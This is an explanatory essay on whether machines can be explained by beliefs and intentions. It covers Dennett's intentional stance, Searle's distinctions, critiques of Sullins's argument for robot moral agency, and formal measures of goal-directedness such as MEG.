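# Explaining Machines by Their Intentions Without Settling Whether the Intentions Are Real

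## What does it mean to explain a machine by its beliefs and intentions?

An intentional explanation accounts for what something does by citing its beliefs, desires, goals or intentions. People often explain one another this way, and they do the same with machines. For example, when a chess program moves a knight towards the middle of the board, its opponent might say that it is attacking because it wants the queen. If the player is right about this goal, the program will take the queen if it can, so the player has reason to move or guard her.

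A programmer could explain the same move from the code. *Computer Chess Programming Theory*, an online guide, gives the core of a simple chess program in about a dozen lines. The routine tries each available move on an internal board and works out how well the opponent could reply. The better the opponent's best reply, the lower the move scores. The routine looks ahead to a fixed depth, then scores the position. The simplest score is the total point value of one side's pieces minus that of the other side's. If a queen counts for nine points and no reply to the knight move saves the opponent's queen, even the best defence leaves the program about nine points better off. No other move scores as high, so the routine returns the knight move. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) had proposed both a formula for scoring positions and the minimax rule, which assumes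 that the opponent will always find the best reply.

The programmer's account doesn't mention wanting, but it is complete in the sense that anyone with enough patience could work through it by hand and arrive at the knight move. The player has no time to do that and doesn't need to. Both explanations lead to the same expectation about the queen. Philosophers disagree about whether the player has also said something true about the program, and whether anything moral could depend on it. The terms used in that disagreement are easy to confuse.

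### Intentionality and intention

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Jeff Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives everyday examples: a belief about the weather in South Bend is about South Bend, the lines on a map of the city are about its streets, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. The object need not exist. The name "Zeus" has intentionality because it purports to be about someone. The term's modern use comes from Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that all and only mental states have this property.

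An intention is a state of aiming or planning to do something, which is much narrower than intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* treats intentions as one of many kinds of mental state that have intentionality, alongside beliefs, hopes, love and hatred. Someone who believes that it is raining has a state with intentionality but need not intend anything. Every intention, however, has intentionality, because it is about something, as an intention to harm a neighbour is about the neighbour. Proving that a robot literally intends harm would therefore prove that it has intentionality, so anyone who leaves its intentionality open also leaves open whether it literally intends anything.

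The adjective "intentional" adds to the confusion. An "intentional act" is one done on purpose, while an "intentional state" is merely a state about something. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) capitalized the word when he meant the philosophical sense, to keep the two apart, but the practice did not spread far.

The two meanings of "intentional", "about something" and "on purpose", cause confusion in the debate over machines. Philip Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, describes an argument by Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson that artefacts have intentional states because they are directed at things outside themselves. A telephone is directed at fingers and ears, and a speed bump at cars. They conclude that a speed bump is an agent and that a pothole, which also slows cars, is not. If "intentional" means "about something", the claim is odd but intelligible,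 since designers meant the bump for cars. A reader who takes the word to mean "on purpose" will think that the bump plans to slow traffic. Powers and Johnson do not hold that view; they trace the bump's directedness to its designers.

The argument at the centre of this subject, in John Sullins's *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, makes the same shift between intention, which is aiming at something, and intentionality, which is being about something. Sullins heads one of his tests "Intentionality", but a robot passes it if its behaviour is so complex that observers must fall back on talk of an "intention" to do good or harm. He adds that nobody has to prove intentionality "in the strongest sense", though that term refers to aboutness. The shift does little harm as long as readers remember that he leaves both aiming and aboutness unproved.

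Sullins says that observers in this position rely on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining conduct by beliefs, desires and intentions. In Brey's example, a man called John drinks some milk because he fears that he is dehydrating and believes that milk will quench his thirst. If John blinks because sand has blown into his eye, the sand explains the blink without any belief or fear. Folk-psychological explanations usually need both a belief and a desire. This applies to the chess player's remark too, since wanting the queen would explain nothing unless the program also had some information about where the queen was.

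Explaining people by their beliefs and intentions helps us get along with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), many philosophers think it also underpins moral and legal practice. A court asks a folk-psychological question when it considers whether a driver meant to hit a pedestrian. Describing machines in the same terms raises the question of whether the same moral and legal consequences follow.

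### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Maps and fuel gauges pose an obvious difficulty for Brentano because they are about things but have no minds. The usual reply, which Speaks sets out, is that a map is about streets only because people made it and read it that way, so its aboutness comes from their minds.

The American philosopher John Searle used three sentences about thirst to distinguish original, derived and as-if intentionality, and Anar Jafarov (2019) goes through them in *Intentionality and Perception*. A person who has drunk nothing all day truly says, "I am thirsty." This sentence reports original intentionality, which Searle also calls "intrinsic". The person desires water, and that desire is about water regardless of how anyone else interprets it. A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" has derived intentionality, because it means that only because French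 speakers use it that way. A gardener who says that the lawn is thirsty ascribes as-if intentionality to it. Despite the label, Searle thinks the lawn has no intentionality at all, not even a weaker grade of it. The gardener's sentence is a handy way of saying that dry grass soaks up water.

The chess program shows why the difference between derived and as-if intentionality matters. A number in its memory stands for the square the queen occupies. That number is about the queen at least in the way that a mark on a map is about a street, since programmers set it up to be. Saying that the program wants the queen is a further claim. Someone who follows Searle will treat it as as-if, like calling a lawn thirsty, but can still accept that the program is full of symbols that mean something to its users. Dennett rejects the whole division between original and non-original intentionality.

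### Agents, patients and blame

In moral philosophy, an agent performs an action and a patient is the person, group or thing that the action affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) defines them in roughly these terms. A moral agent is something whose conduct can be morally right or wrong, and a moral patient is something that others can wrong or to which they owe moral consideration. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, while most healthy adults are both.

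Many writers ask more of a moral agent than this. Brey found no agreed definition, but he found that existing ones tend to describe moral agents as beings that can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, are expected to live up to moral standards, and are responsible for what they do. He concludes that only rational adult human beings qualify on that conception. Anyone who calls a robot a moral agent is therefore either making a startling claim about robots or using a less demanding notion of agency, and it helps to find out which before objecting.

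Some of the thinner notions come from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, who separates accountability from responsibility. In his usage, an agent is accountable if it is the source of a good or bad action, and responsible if it is a fitting target of praise or blame. If a three-year-old lets off the handbrake of a parked car and the car rolls into a cyclist, the child is accountable for the harm but not responsible for it. Floridi and his co-author J. W. Sanders want to say something similar about software. As Sullins paraphrases them, when a program's autonomous behaviour does harm beyond some threshold of tolerance, we can count that behaviour as morally bad without settling whether the program has a mind.

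Other writers use these words differently. Brey uses "accountability" for the kind of responsibility that appeals to standards a community shares, so in his sense the three-year-old is not accountable either. Many apparent disagreements about whether machines can be "accountable" are differences in how writers use the word.

Full responsibility requires more than Floridi's accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses require that the person had some causal control over the outcome, was able to know and consider the likely consequences, and was free to choose. Floridi's accountability requires only something like the first condition. The freedom condition can cause confusion because engineers and philosophers use "autonomous" differently. Engineers call a robot autonomous when it can carry out complex tasks for long periods without a human operator, while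 philosophers who call a person autonomous usually mean that she acts on her own thoughts and motives.

### Four questions that people run together

Saying that a machine did something because it wanted to may raise four questions: whether the explanation is useful, whether it is true, whether the machine is conscious, and whether it is fair to blame the machine. These questions call for quite different evidence.

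Usefulness is the easiest to check. A chess player who expects the program to go for the queen can see over many games whether such predictions are usually right. Dennett thought in 1971 that they plainly were. The best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, and an opponent did better to ask what a rational player would do in the machine's place.

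Explaining a machine by its beliefs can be useful even when it is hard to establish whether the explanation is true, as a case reported by Dennett shows. A designer of chess programs complained of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, since opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board, yet no such rule was written in the program. Robert Cummins's *Inexplicit Information* (1986) describes several quite different mechanisms that could produce such play. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring formula rewards aggression, and few opening moves are aggressive, it will reach the queen too soon. Or its tactics for controlling the centre might be poor, so that good opponents regularly draw the queen out. In that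 case, the goal of bringing the queen out early is the opponent's. Or the code might contain an explicit instruction to bring the queen out early.

Even with the plain instruction, Cummins denies that the program believes it should bring out its queen. It carries out a rule, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. He requires a belief to be a representation inside the system that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and that can be assessed against evidence. This standard does not rule out machine beliefs in general, since the same program represents where the pieces stand, and Cummins thinks those representations can play something like the role of beliefs. But the designer's remark predicts the play equally well under each of his hypotheses, and by his standard it is not literally true under any of them.

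One can reject the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "heavy-duty" readings of folk psychology, on which talk of beliefs commits the speaker to inner states that cause behaviour, from "light-duty" readings, which carry no such commitment. On a light-duty reading, the designer may have said all there was to say. Cummins's cases cannot decide between the readings, but they show that successful prediction alone does not establish the heavy-duty one.

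Consciousness is also a separate matter. A system is conscious if it experiences anything, and in humans experience and aboutness do not always go together. Searle's example is undirected anxiety, which a person feels but which is not about anything. People also keep their beliefs about the weather during dreamless sleep. So even a proof that the chess program has beliefs would not show, without further argument, that it feels anything when it loses.

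None of the other answers is enough to settle questions of blame. The newborn is conscious but blameless. A mouse that runs from a cat very plausibly wants to get away, but nobody holds it responsible. According to Sullins, Dennett's later condition for culpability was higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs about beliefs and desires about desires, whether one's own or another's. Dennett did not think any existing machine had it, but he saw no reason why a future one couldn't.

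Philosophers disagree about which questions about a machine's beliefs, consciousness and moral agency can be answered while the others stay open. In 1971, Dennett claimed only that we can treat a chess computer as having beliefs and desires without taking a view on whether it is conscious or a moral agent. Sullins goes further. He thinks a robot is a moral agent if it works without direct human control, behaves as though it had duties to others, and we cannot explain its behaviour without appealing to intentions. Its beliefs may be "merely apparent" and it may have no consciousness. On the standard view, as Brey describes it, an action is behaviour caused by intentional states, so a robot without such states does not act and cannot be a moral agent. Sullins is closer to this view than he first appears, since he requires that the robot's "beliefs, or programs" cause its behaviour, but he does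 not require them to be beliefs in any stricter sense.

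## How does the argument from complex behaviour to moral agency go?

Sullins begins with a nurse, who has duties to her patients, and asks whether a robot that took over her work would take over her duties too. He considers three answers. The moral side of the situation might be an illusion created by the robot's humanlike looks or clever programming. It might be partly real, with the robot lacking something that a full moral agent has. Or it might be as real as it is with a human nurse, which is the answer he defends.

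Sullins published the paper in the *International Review of Information Ethics* in December 2006. The text on PhilArchive is a later revision, in which he cites work from 2009 and answers a critic. He reprinted the paper in 2011 with the same references as the revision. The tests for moral agency read almost the same in the journal and in the revision.

Sullins argues against the view that a robot is just a tool. When one person hurts another with a hammer, we blame the person, not the hammer. If robots are like hammers, all the moral questions about them concern their users and designers. He thinks guide dogs show that this view is too simple. People have bred dogs for human purposes for thousands of years, so he is willing to call a guide dog a technology. Yet when a dog leads a blind person safely across a road, we praise the dog as well as its trainer.

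He gives two reasons for thinking that the dog deserves the praise. The first is that anything that performs its function well shares in the value of what it helps people do. He also suggests, more contentiously, that a dog has wants, desires and a well-being of its own, which give it a claim to moral rights and perhaps to "some meagre moral responsibilities".

A good hammer also performs its function well, so only the dog's wants set it apart from a hammer. The dog's wants are real, but Sullins's tests leave open whether a robot has any. The guide dog shows that something can be more than a tool even though people bred and trained it for a purpose. Sullins needs a further argument to show that apparent wants would also make something more than a tool.

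### The argument step by step

Sullins does not number his premises, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans are moral agents.
2. Nobody can prove that humans have intentionality in the strongest sense, and humans may not have robust free will either.
3. So a moral agent does not need provable intentionality or robust free will.
4. A moral agent needs only to work without another agent's direct control, to behave in ways that observers must explain by an intention to do good or harm, and to behave as though it had a responsibility to someone else.
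5. A robot could do all of this.
6. So a robot could be a moral agent, even if it is neither a person nor conscious.

The remark about free will in step 2 is a reply to Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that his laboratory's robot PERI was not a moral agent because it could only do what its program determined. In step 4, Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders's proposal to describe agents at a level of abstraction that leaves out minds.

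Most of the difficulty lies between steps 3 and 4. Deborah Johnson, who with Powers made the argument about speed bumps, holds that a moral agent must have beliefs, desires and intentions that cause what it does, whether or not anyone can prove it has them. A painting is a Vermeer only if Vermeer painted it, even if no expert can establish who did. Similarly, moral agency might depend on real intentions even if nobody can prove they exist. Step 3 is therefore compatible with Johnson's view, and Sullins needs some other reason to think the appearance of intention is enough.

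### Autonomy

A robot passes the autonomy test if no other agent or user directly controls it. Telerobots, or remote-controlled machines, such as the Predator drone fail because their operators make the major decisions. A robot vacuum that works out its own route passes. Sullins compares programmers to parents, who influence what their children do without being its only cause. In 2006 he inferred that the robot itself was "a possible location for moral agency". In the revision he writes, slightly more cautiously, of "a certain amount of" moral agency.

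He does not think autonomy is enough, since bacteria and computer viruses have it too. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, the philosopher Fabio Tollon gives an example that supports this view. A military drone flies itself to a location programmed by a human, and its strike kills civilians because the human chose the wrong place. The drone was autonomous from take-off, but the mistake was the human's, and we would not hold the drone responsible.

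Tollon also doubts that we can clearly say when a system is autonomous. If an error occurs while it is running, engineers take it back, repair it and restart it, so its eventual performance is partly their work. He would rather ask how independent a machine is of its designers, which is a matter of degree. Sullins could agree, because he already ascribes more agency to robots that are better at achieving their goals. But he would then need to say how much independence counts as "significant", which he doesn't do.

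### Behaviour that seems intended

Sullins words the intention test in three ways, and very different machines would pass depending on the wording. The strictest is in his abstract, where a robot passes when we can explain its behaviour "only by ascribing to it" a predisposition or intention to do good or harm. In the body of the paper, the behaviour need only be complex enough that one is "forced to rely" on such talk. A sentence later, he says that a machine is a moral agent if its programming and environment lead it to do good or harm and its actions are "seemingly deliberate and calculated".

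Suppose a care robot moves in front of the door whenever a confused patient tries to go out at night. This protects him and looks deliberate, so the robot counts as a moral agent if seeming deliberate is enough. Many very simple machines would count too, so one could object that Sullins makes moral agency too easy to attain.

Now suppose the engineers wrote a single rule: after ten o'clock, if the sensor detects someone at the door, go to the door. Once the patient's family know the rule, they can explain and predict the robot's behaviour without mentioning any intention. The robot therefore fails if its behaviour must be so complex that they have to mention one. A more capable robot might pass. It might bring the patient his coat when his daughter comes to take him out, let him leave during a fire, and ring a neighbour if he slips out anyway. No short rule covers all of this, and the family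 could hardly predict what the robot will do without assuming it is trying to keep him safe.

The engineers may be able to explain the robot's behaviour without supposing an intention. With the code and the logs, they might trace each action to its cause, as a programmer could trace the knight move in the chess program. The robot would then fail the test as worded in the abstract. Taken literally, the word "only" might exclude every machine ever built.

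Sullins probably doesn't mean it that literally. He says we should ask his questions from "a reasonable level of abstraction", and the family's everyday view of the robot seems reasonable. The version in which complexity forces us to talk of intentions therefore fits the rest of his paper best. It also helps explain why complexity should matter, since we can easily explain a simple machine's behaviour without mentioning intentions. However, it leaves unclear whether the family or the engineers must be forced to talk this way.

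Every version of the argument requires that the machine appear to intend good or harm. Dennett's chess computers would therefore not qualify as moral agents, however complex their play became, because capturing a queen harms nobody.

### Apparent responsibility

To pass the responsibility test, a robot must behave in a way that makes sense only if we assume it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. Sullins's example is a robot carer, which fills a social role that comes with duties. We can make sense of what it does only by ascribing to it the "belief" that it has a duty to care for its patients. The belief may be merely apparent, as long as it leads the robot to act when a moral problem arises.

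Sullins's wording is too narrow because it requires an apparent responsibility to a moral agent. Newborn babies are not moral agents, so a robot nurse that looked after them and had no duties to anyone else would fail this requirement. Sullins presumably does not want that result. He could avoid it by requiring an apparent responsibility to either a moral agent or a moral patient.

His description of the robot carer raises a harder problem, because he says its programming must be complex enough that it "understands" its role in the health-care system. If he means real understanding, he is requiring a real mental state after saying that the robot's beliefs need not be real. He is more consistent if he means apparent understanding. A robot would then meet the requirement if it adjusted its care to each patient's needs and deferred to a doctor when it should, whether or not it understood anything.

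### Can anyone prove that humans have intentions?

Sullins claims in one sentence that nobody can prove strong intentionality in humans. The claim rests on the old problem of other minds. I sometimes know directly that I am in pain, or that I believe today is Tuesday, but I never know such things directly about anyone else. When another person burns her hand and cries out, I have to infer that it hurts.

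In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) develops this into an argument for machine moral agency, directed against Johnson's requirement that moral agents have inner mental states. He argues that our only evidence of such states in other people is their outward behaviour. Opening someone's skull would not reveal what she believes. If moral agents had to have verifiable inner states, humans would not qualify either, and any acceptable theory has to count humans as moral agents. He therefore proposes to judge both humans and machines by their observable behaviour. *Do others mind?* (2021) gives a journal version of the same argument.

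Like Sullins, Tollon shifts from whether agents have mental states to whether we can verify that they do, though Johnson required only that agents have them. He also sets a very high standard of proof when he says that we cannot prove "with certainty" that other people have inner states. Hardly anyone thinks we need certainty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005) points out, we can know something without knowing it directly.

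We also have evidence about other people that we don't have about robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes two grounds that John Stuart Mill gave in 1865 for believing that other people have feelings. The first is that they have bodies like mine, and I know in my own case that such a body is a condition of having feelings. The second is that they show the outward signs that feelings cause in me. A robot carer might show all the outward signs, but it doesn't have a body like mine.

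Alec Hyslop, a philosopher who defends this kind of argument, explains that the body matters because we can safely infer similar effects from similar causes, but not the reverse. Behaviour that resembles mine may have a quite different cause. But if states of my brain produce my thoughts and feelings, similar states of your brain should produce similar ones in you. Critics object that this generalises from a single case, my own. Hyslop thinks one case is enough if it establishes the causal link. Either way, the inference gives no reason to think that a robot without a brain has thoughts or feelings.

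Many philosophers now prefer to argue instead that other people's minds are the best explanation of their behaviour, much as electrons are the best explanation of what physicists observe. This argument is more promising for robots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders think it can support belief in the minds of creatures that behave, think and feel quite differently from us. But a robot's program provides a competing explanation of its behaviour, which is especially strong for some machines. Developers train language models to reproduce human conversation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that this gives us an explanation of the models' humanlike behaviour that we lack for animals, since an animal doesn't acquire the signs of pain by imitating creatures in pain.

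How much this matters depends on which mental states are in question. Shared biology and one's own case seem to matter most for experiences, because it is hard to see how I could know what pain feels like without having felt it. Beliefs and intentions may be different, because if a state counts as a belief because of how it guides behaviour, it may not matter much whether it is realised in neurons or silicon. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) take roughly this line in *Deflating Deflationism*. They accept that we have "a lot more to go on" when we meet another human face to face, but they doubt that skin or a circulatory system matters in principle. They would let people ascribe beliefs and desires to chatbots until there is a good reason to stop, but they advise much more caution about consciousness. Someone who shares Searle's view of original intentionality will reject this treatment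 of belief as well.

Sullins is right that it would be unfair to demand certainty about a robot's intentions when nobody can be certain about a neighbour's. But that doesn't mean the evidence is equally good in both cases, or that behaviour is the only evidence we could ever have. Researchers can examine the inside of an artificial system in ways that nobody examines a neighbour, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such work supplements behavioural evidence with evidence about a model's internal representations.

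The problem of other minds doesn't tell us what moral agency consists in. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) contrasts two conclusions that philosophers have drawn from it. Floridi and Sanders conclude that moral agency doesn't require inner mental states. Johansson concludes only that we should treat anything that shows the usual outward signs of mental states as if it had them, while allowing that moral agency may really require them. Johansson's conclusion is safer, because the problem of other minds is only a difficulty about evidence. Sullins goes further and says that a machine that passes his tests is a moral agent.

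If engineers examined the robot carer and found good evidence that nothing in it represents the patient's welfare, they would have a reason, on Johansson's approach, to stop treating it as a moral agent. On Sullins's approach, they would have one only if their discovery also gave the rest of us another way to make sense of what the robot does.

### Which robots would qualify?

Sullins says that a robot carer that passed all his tests would be a remarkable machine, but that nobody can offer one yet. He says that less capable machines would not be full moral agents and warns people not to employ them as if they were. Yet he also promises, before the tests, to argue for the moral agency of robots "even at the humble level" of the technology of the time. He concludes that even the modest robots of that time are moral agents "of a sort", under certain levels of abstraction.

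It is hard to reconcile these claims by saying that moral agency comes in degrees and that existing robots have a little of it. Sullins gives the guide dog at most meagre responsibilities, and he says that no present or near-future robot is as cognitively robust as a guide dog. The robots of 2006 would then have had even less moral agency than the dog. He clearly does grant moral consideration to machines that fall short of the carer, so that we would need a good reason to destroy one or to inhibit its actions. But this concerns how people should treat robots, and it could be true even if nothing a robot did was ever right or wrong.

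He might say instead that existing robots pass all the tests if we describe them in the right way. A robot vacuum that steers around a sleeping cat could seem like a careful servant if we ignored enough about how it works. But he asks for a reasonable level of abstraction, and he doesn't explain why ignoring that much would be reasonable. His tests support the claim about future carers better than they support the claim about the robots of his own day.

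The roboticist Ronald Arkin complained in 2007 that Sullins's view "unnecessarily complicates" assigning responsibility for immoral acts. In the revision, Sullins replies that machines won't be our moral equals for some time, but that we should watch how they develop and grant them that status as soon as they deserve it. Until then, he would treat police and military robots like guard dogs and give most of the praise or blame to their owners and operators. Someone who regards robots as tools would recommend something similar. Sullins doesn't say who should bear the remaining blame, so Arkin's complaint still has some force.

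### Rights for robots

According to Sullins, a robot that passed all the tests would have moral rights as well as responsibilities, whether or not it was a person. He thinks it is logically possible, though unlikely soon, for robots to have a higher moral status than ours, because they might be more autonomous than most humans, with clearer intentions and a finer sense of responsibility. He cites the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who suggested that we could build machines with the best human tendencies and without the nasty ones that evolution gave us.

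Sullins offers little argument for the step from agency to rights. Behdadi and Munthe separate the question of whether a machine can do wrong from the question of whether anyone can wrong it. An ethical theory can link the two by making moral agency a ground for moral consideration, but the theory needs a defence. Tollon also keeps the questions separate, and thinks machines are or will very soon be moral agents but may become moral patients only later, if at all.

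The step is especially awkward for Sullins because he bases a guide dog's claim to rights on its wants, desires and well-being. His robot carer needs only apparent beliefs and intentions, and it may have no consciousness. If its wants are also merely apparent, switching it off may frustrate no real want, and it is hard to say what its rights would protect.

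## When does behaviour require an intentional explanation?

In his intention test, Sullins assumes that some behaviour is so complex that observers have to describe it in terms of intentions. He doesn't say how anyone could tell when a machine has reached that point. Dennett spent two decades working out when it is useful to explain something by its beliefs and desires, and since 2018 several groups of computer scientists have tried to turn his answer into a measurement.

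### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of physics. To predict a chess computer's next move, she would have to know the state of every circuit and calculate how the current will flow. Nobody does this for a whole game, but people predict falling stones this way, and they return to the physical stance when machines break down. If the computer stops in mid-game because its fan has jammed, neither its code nor its position on the board will explain why.

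The design stance leaves out most of the physics. People who set an alarm clock for seven expect it to ring at seven because they know what an alarm clock is for, though few of them know what is inside it. The programmer who predicted the knight move by working through the chess program's code was also taking the design stance. Her prediction depends on the computer working as its designers intended, so it would be wrong if the fan jammed.

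Her opponent took the intentional stance. Dennett sets out the procedure in *True Believers* (1981). The predictor treats the system as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its purpose and its place in the world. She then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. The chess player assumes that the program knows where the pieces stand and wants to win, looks for its best move, and expects it to play that move. This is the riskiest of the stances because the prediction can fail if the computer is broken or if its designers did a poor job. Anyone who expected sound opening play from the program that brought its queen out early would have been wrong until he noticed the habit.

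People can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. Dennett's example is a lectern, which we can describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could predict that without mentioning beliefs or wants. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate for an intentional explanation. We can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder, and therefore turns on the heating. But a householder who knows that the switch closes below 20 degrees can make the same prediction just as easily.

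Dennett doesn't draw a sharp line between thermostats and people. He thinks a thermostat has too few links to the world for its states to be about anything in particular. With a different sensor, the same switch could regulate the water level in a tank, so nothing inside the thermostat is specifically about heat. If the thermostat could also see the room, order fuel and choose between a stove and a boiler, far fewer situations would fit its inner states, and it would be harder to find a simpler description that worked as well as "it believes the room is cold".

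Daniel Dennett later defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. The philosopher Christian List (2025) starts from this definition in *Can AI systems have free will?* A lectern doesn't meet the definition because intentional predictions about it are useless. Such predictions about a thermostat can be useful, but there are very few of them to make.

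### What a perfect physicist would miss

Dennett argues that the intentional stance is more than a shortcut for people who can't do the physics. He imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour by calculating the motion of every particle. A Martian and an Earthling watch a woman answer the telephone. Her husband says he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate, among many other things, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so miss another vehicle. He can't understand how the Earthling knew, without such calculations, that the man who went into the shop would get back into the car.

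So far this shows only that the Earthling is quicker. Dennett also claims that the Martian may overlook something. His example is a stockbroker who orders 500 shares. The Martians could predict every movement of the broker's fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. But the market would have reacted the same way if he had used a different telephone or different words. A Martian who doesn't know this has missed a regularity, even though he has predicted every particle correctly.

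The Martian could simulate the alternatives too, but he would need a way to pick them out from everything else the broker's body might have done, and "ways of ordering 500 shares" is not a category of physics. This is a better argument than the one about speed, because more computing power wouldn't solve the problem.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett says that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. For example, if a grid of 900 dots forms alternating black and white bars, listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If a faulty printer reverses nine of the dots, we can describe the bars and list the nine exceptions. Locating each exception takes about ten bits, so the whole description needs roughly 90 bits, plus a few more for the bars. If the printer reverses each dot with a probability of one half, the bars disappear and we can expect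 to do no better than the full list.

Dennett thinks beliefs and desires pick out a pattern of this kind in behaviour. He illustrates the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours, so anyone who follows the rule can calculate the grid's future exactly. But some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid and keep their shape, and predicting where a glider will go is much quicker than recalculating every cell. In principle, one could build a computer out of gliders and similar shapes and program it to play chess. Someone who recognised the game could then predict what a huge number of cells would do by thinking about good chess moves.

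Someone who predicts the grid by attributing beliefs and desires might sometimes be wrong, while a person who calculated every cell from the rule never would be. The rule is therefore complete without beliefs and desires, which describe an order in the grid that is hard to see cell by cell. Whether that order amounts to real beliefs is a separate question.

### Convenient, best available or indispensable

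*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (John McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and when it is useful. McCarthy thought it legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs was most useful for machines whose workings we don't know, although it was most straightforward for machines we already understand. He accepted, for example, that a thermostat can believe the room is too hot, too cold or all right, though we can understand a thermostat without saying so.

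McCarthy added that it is perhaps never logically necessary to ascribe mental qualities, even to humans. If he is right, nothing logically forces us to explain humans by their intentions, so humans would fail Sullins's test if "forced" is taken literally. But Sullins takes it for granted that humans are moral agents.

There are at least three weaker claims that one could make about an intentional explanation:

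- It is convenient if people have another explanation that would serve them but takes more trouble. The family whose care robot follows the ten o'clock rule can say that it wants to keep the patient indoors, but they could also quote the rule.
- It is the best available if it does better than any other explanation that people actually have. Dennett thought this was true of the best chess computers in 1971.
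- It is indispensable if any explanation that left out the intention would miss something, however much its users knew. Dennett's argument about the stockbroker supports this claim for people.

Convenience is too weak a standard for Sullins, because nobody with a workable alternative is forced to use an intentional explanation. Indispensability is a demanding standard, but humans may well meet it. According to List, if we stopped explaining people by their goals and choices, economists, historians and judges would have to treat them as physical systems moved by outside factors, like air molecules. It is much less clear what anyone would lose by no longer saying that a care robot wants something.

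The "best available" reading fits Sullins's paper best, because complexity is mainly an obstacle for people who don't have a better explanation. But this reading has the awkward consequence that a robot could lose its moral agency because an engineer published a short rule that predicted its behaviour, though nothing about the robot had changed.

### A robot that goes to a lamp

We can compare two explanations of behaviour by calculating how probable the behaviour would be under each. Suppose a small robot can move in four directions, and in nine of ten trials it moves towards a lamp placed near it. Perhaps it is seeking the lamp and sometimes makes mistakes. We can model this by giving the move towards the lamp a probability of 0.9 and each of the other three moves a probability of 1/30. The probability of the ten observed moves is then 0.9⁹ × 1/30, or about 0.013. If the robot moved at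 random, it would be 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The trials therefore favour the lamp-seeking model over random movement by about 13,500 to 1.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base a general measure on this kind of comparison. They start from Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us to predict it. A system may pursue a goal well or badly, so they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they find the most random way of choosing that achieves it. The resulting model assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how well it pursues it. They then take whichever of these models best predicts the system's actual choices. For a single decision, the score is

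average of ln(probability the model gives to the chosen move) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)

and for a series of decisions they add the scores together. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

Their example is a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two moves. The lamp robot scores 0.95 per trial, and the maximum for four moves is 1.39. Multiplying 0.95 by the ten trials and undoing the logarithm recovers the odds of about 13,500 to 1.

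A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect, which seems right. More surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeded or failed by accident. They also describe a version that would give the fleeing mouse a negative score. In an experiment on a small grid, they made a goal easier to reach by adding target squares. Even the best strategies then scored lower for that goal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

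However, MEG always compares a goal with random behaviour, and people who doubt that a robot has goals seldom think it moves at random. The lamp robot might have a light sensor on each side and a circuit that turns it towards the brighter side. A model of this reflex, with the same allowance for faults, predicts all ten trials exactly as well as the lamp-seeking model, so the odds of 13,500 to 1 support both equally.

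### Adding better rivals

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a test that includes rivals of this kind. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device description says directly how the system responds to its inputs, while an agent description names a goal and leaves us to work out which actions would serve it. At the start, they give agents and devices a probability of one half each. After they have observed some behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

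P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same average for the device descriptions.

The test used a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. In the device descriptions, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was in front of it. The odds strongly favoured the device descriptions when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent descriptions by more than 900 to 1. They also favoured the agent descriptions when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even an inefficient route to it was evidence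 of a goal.

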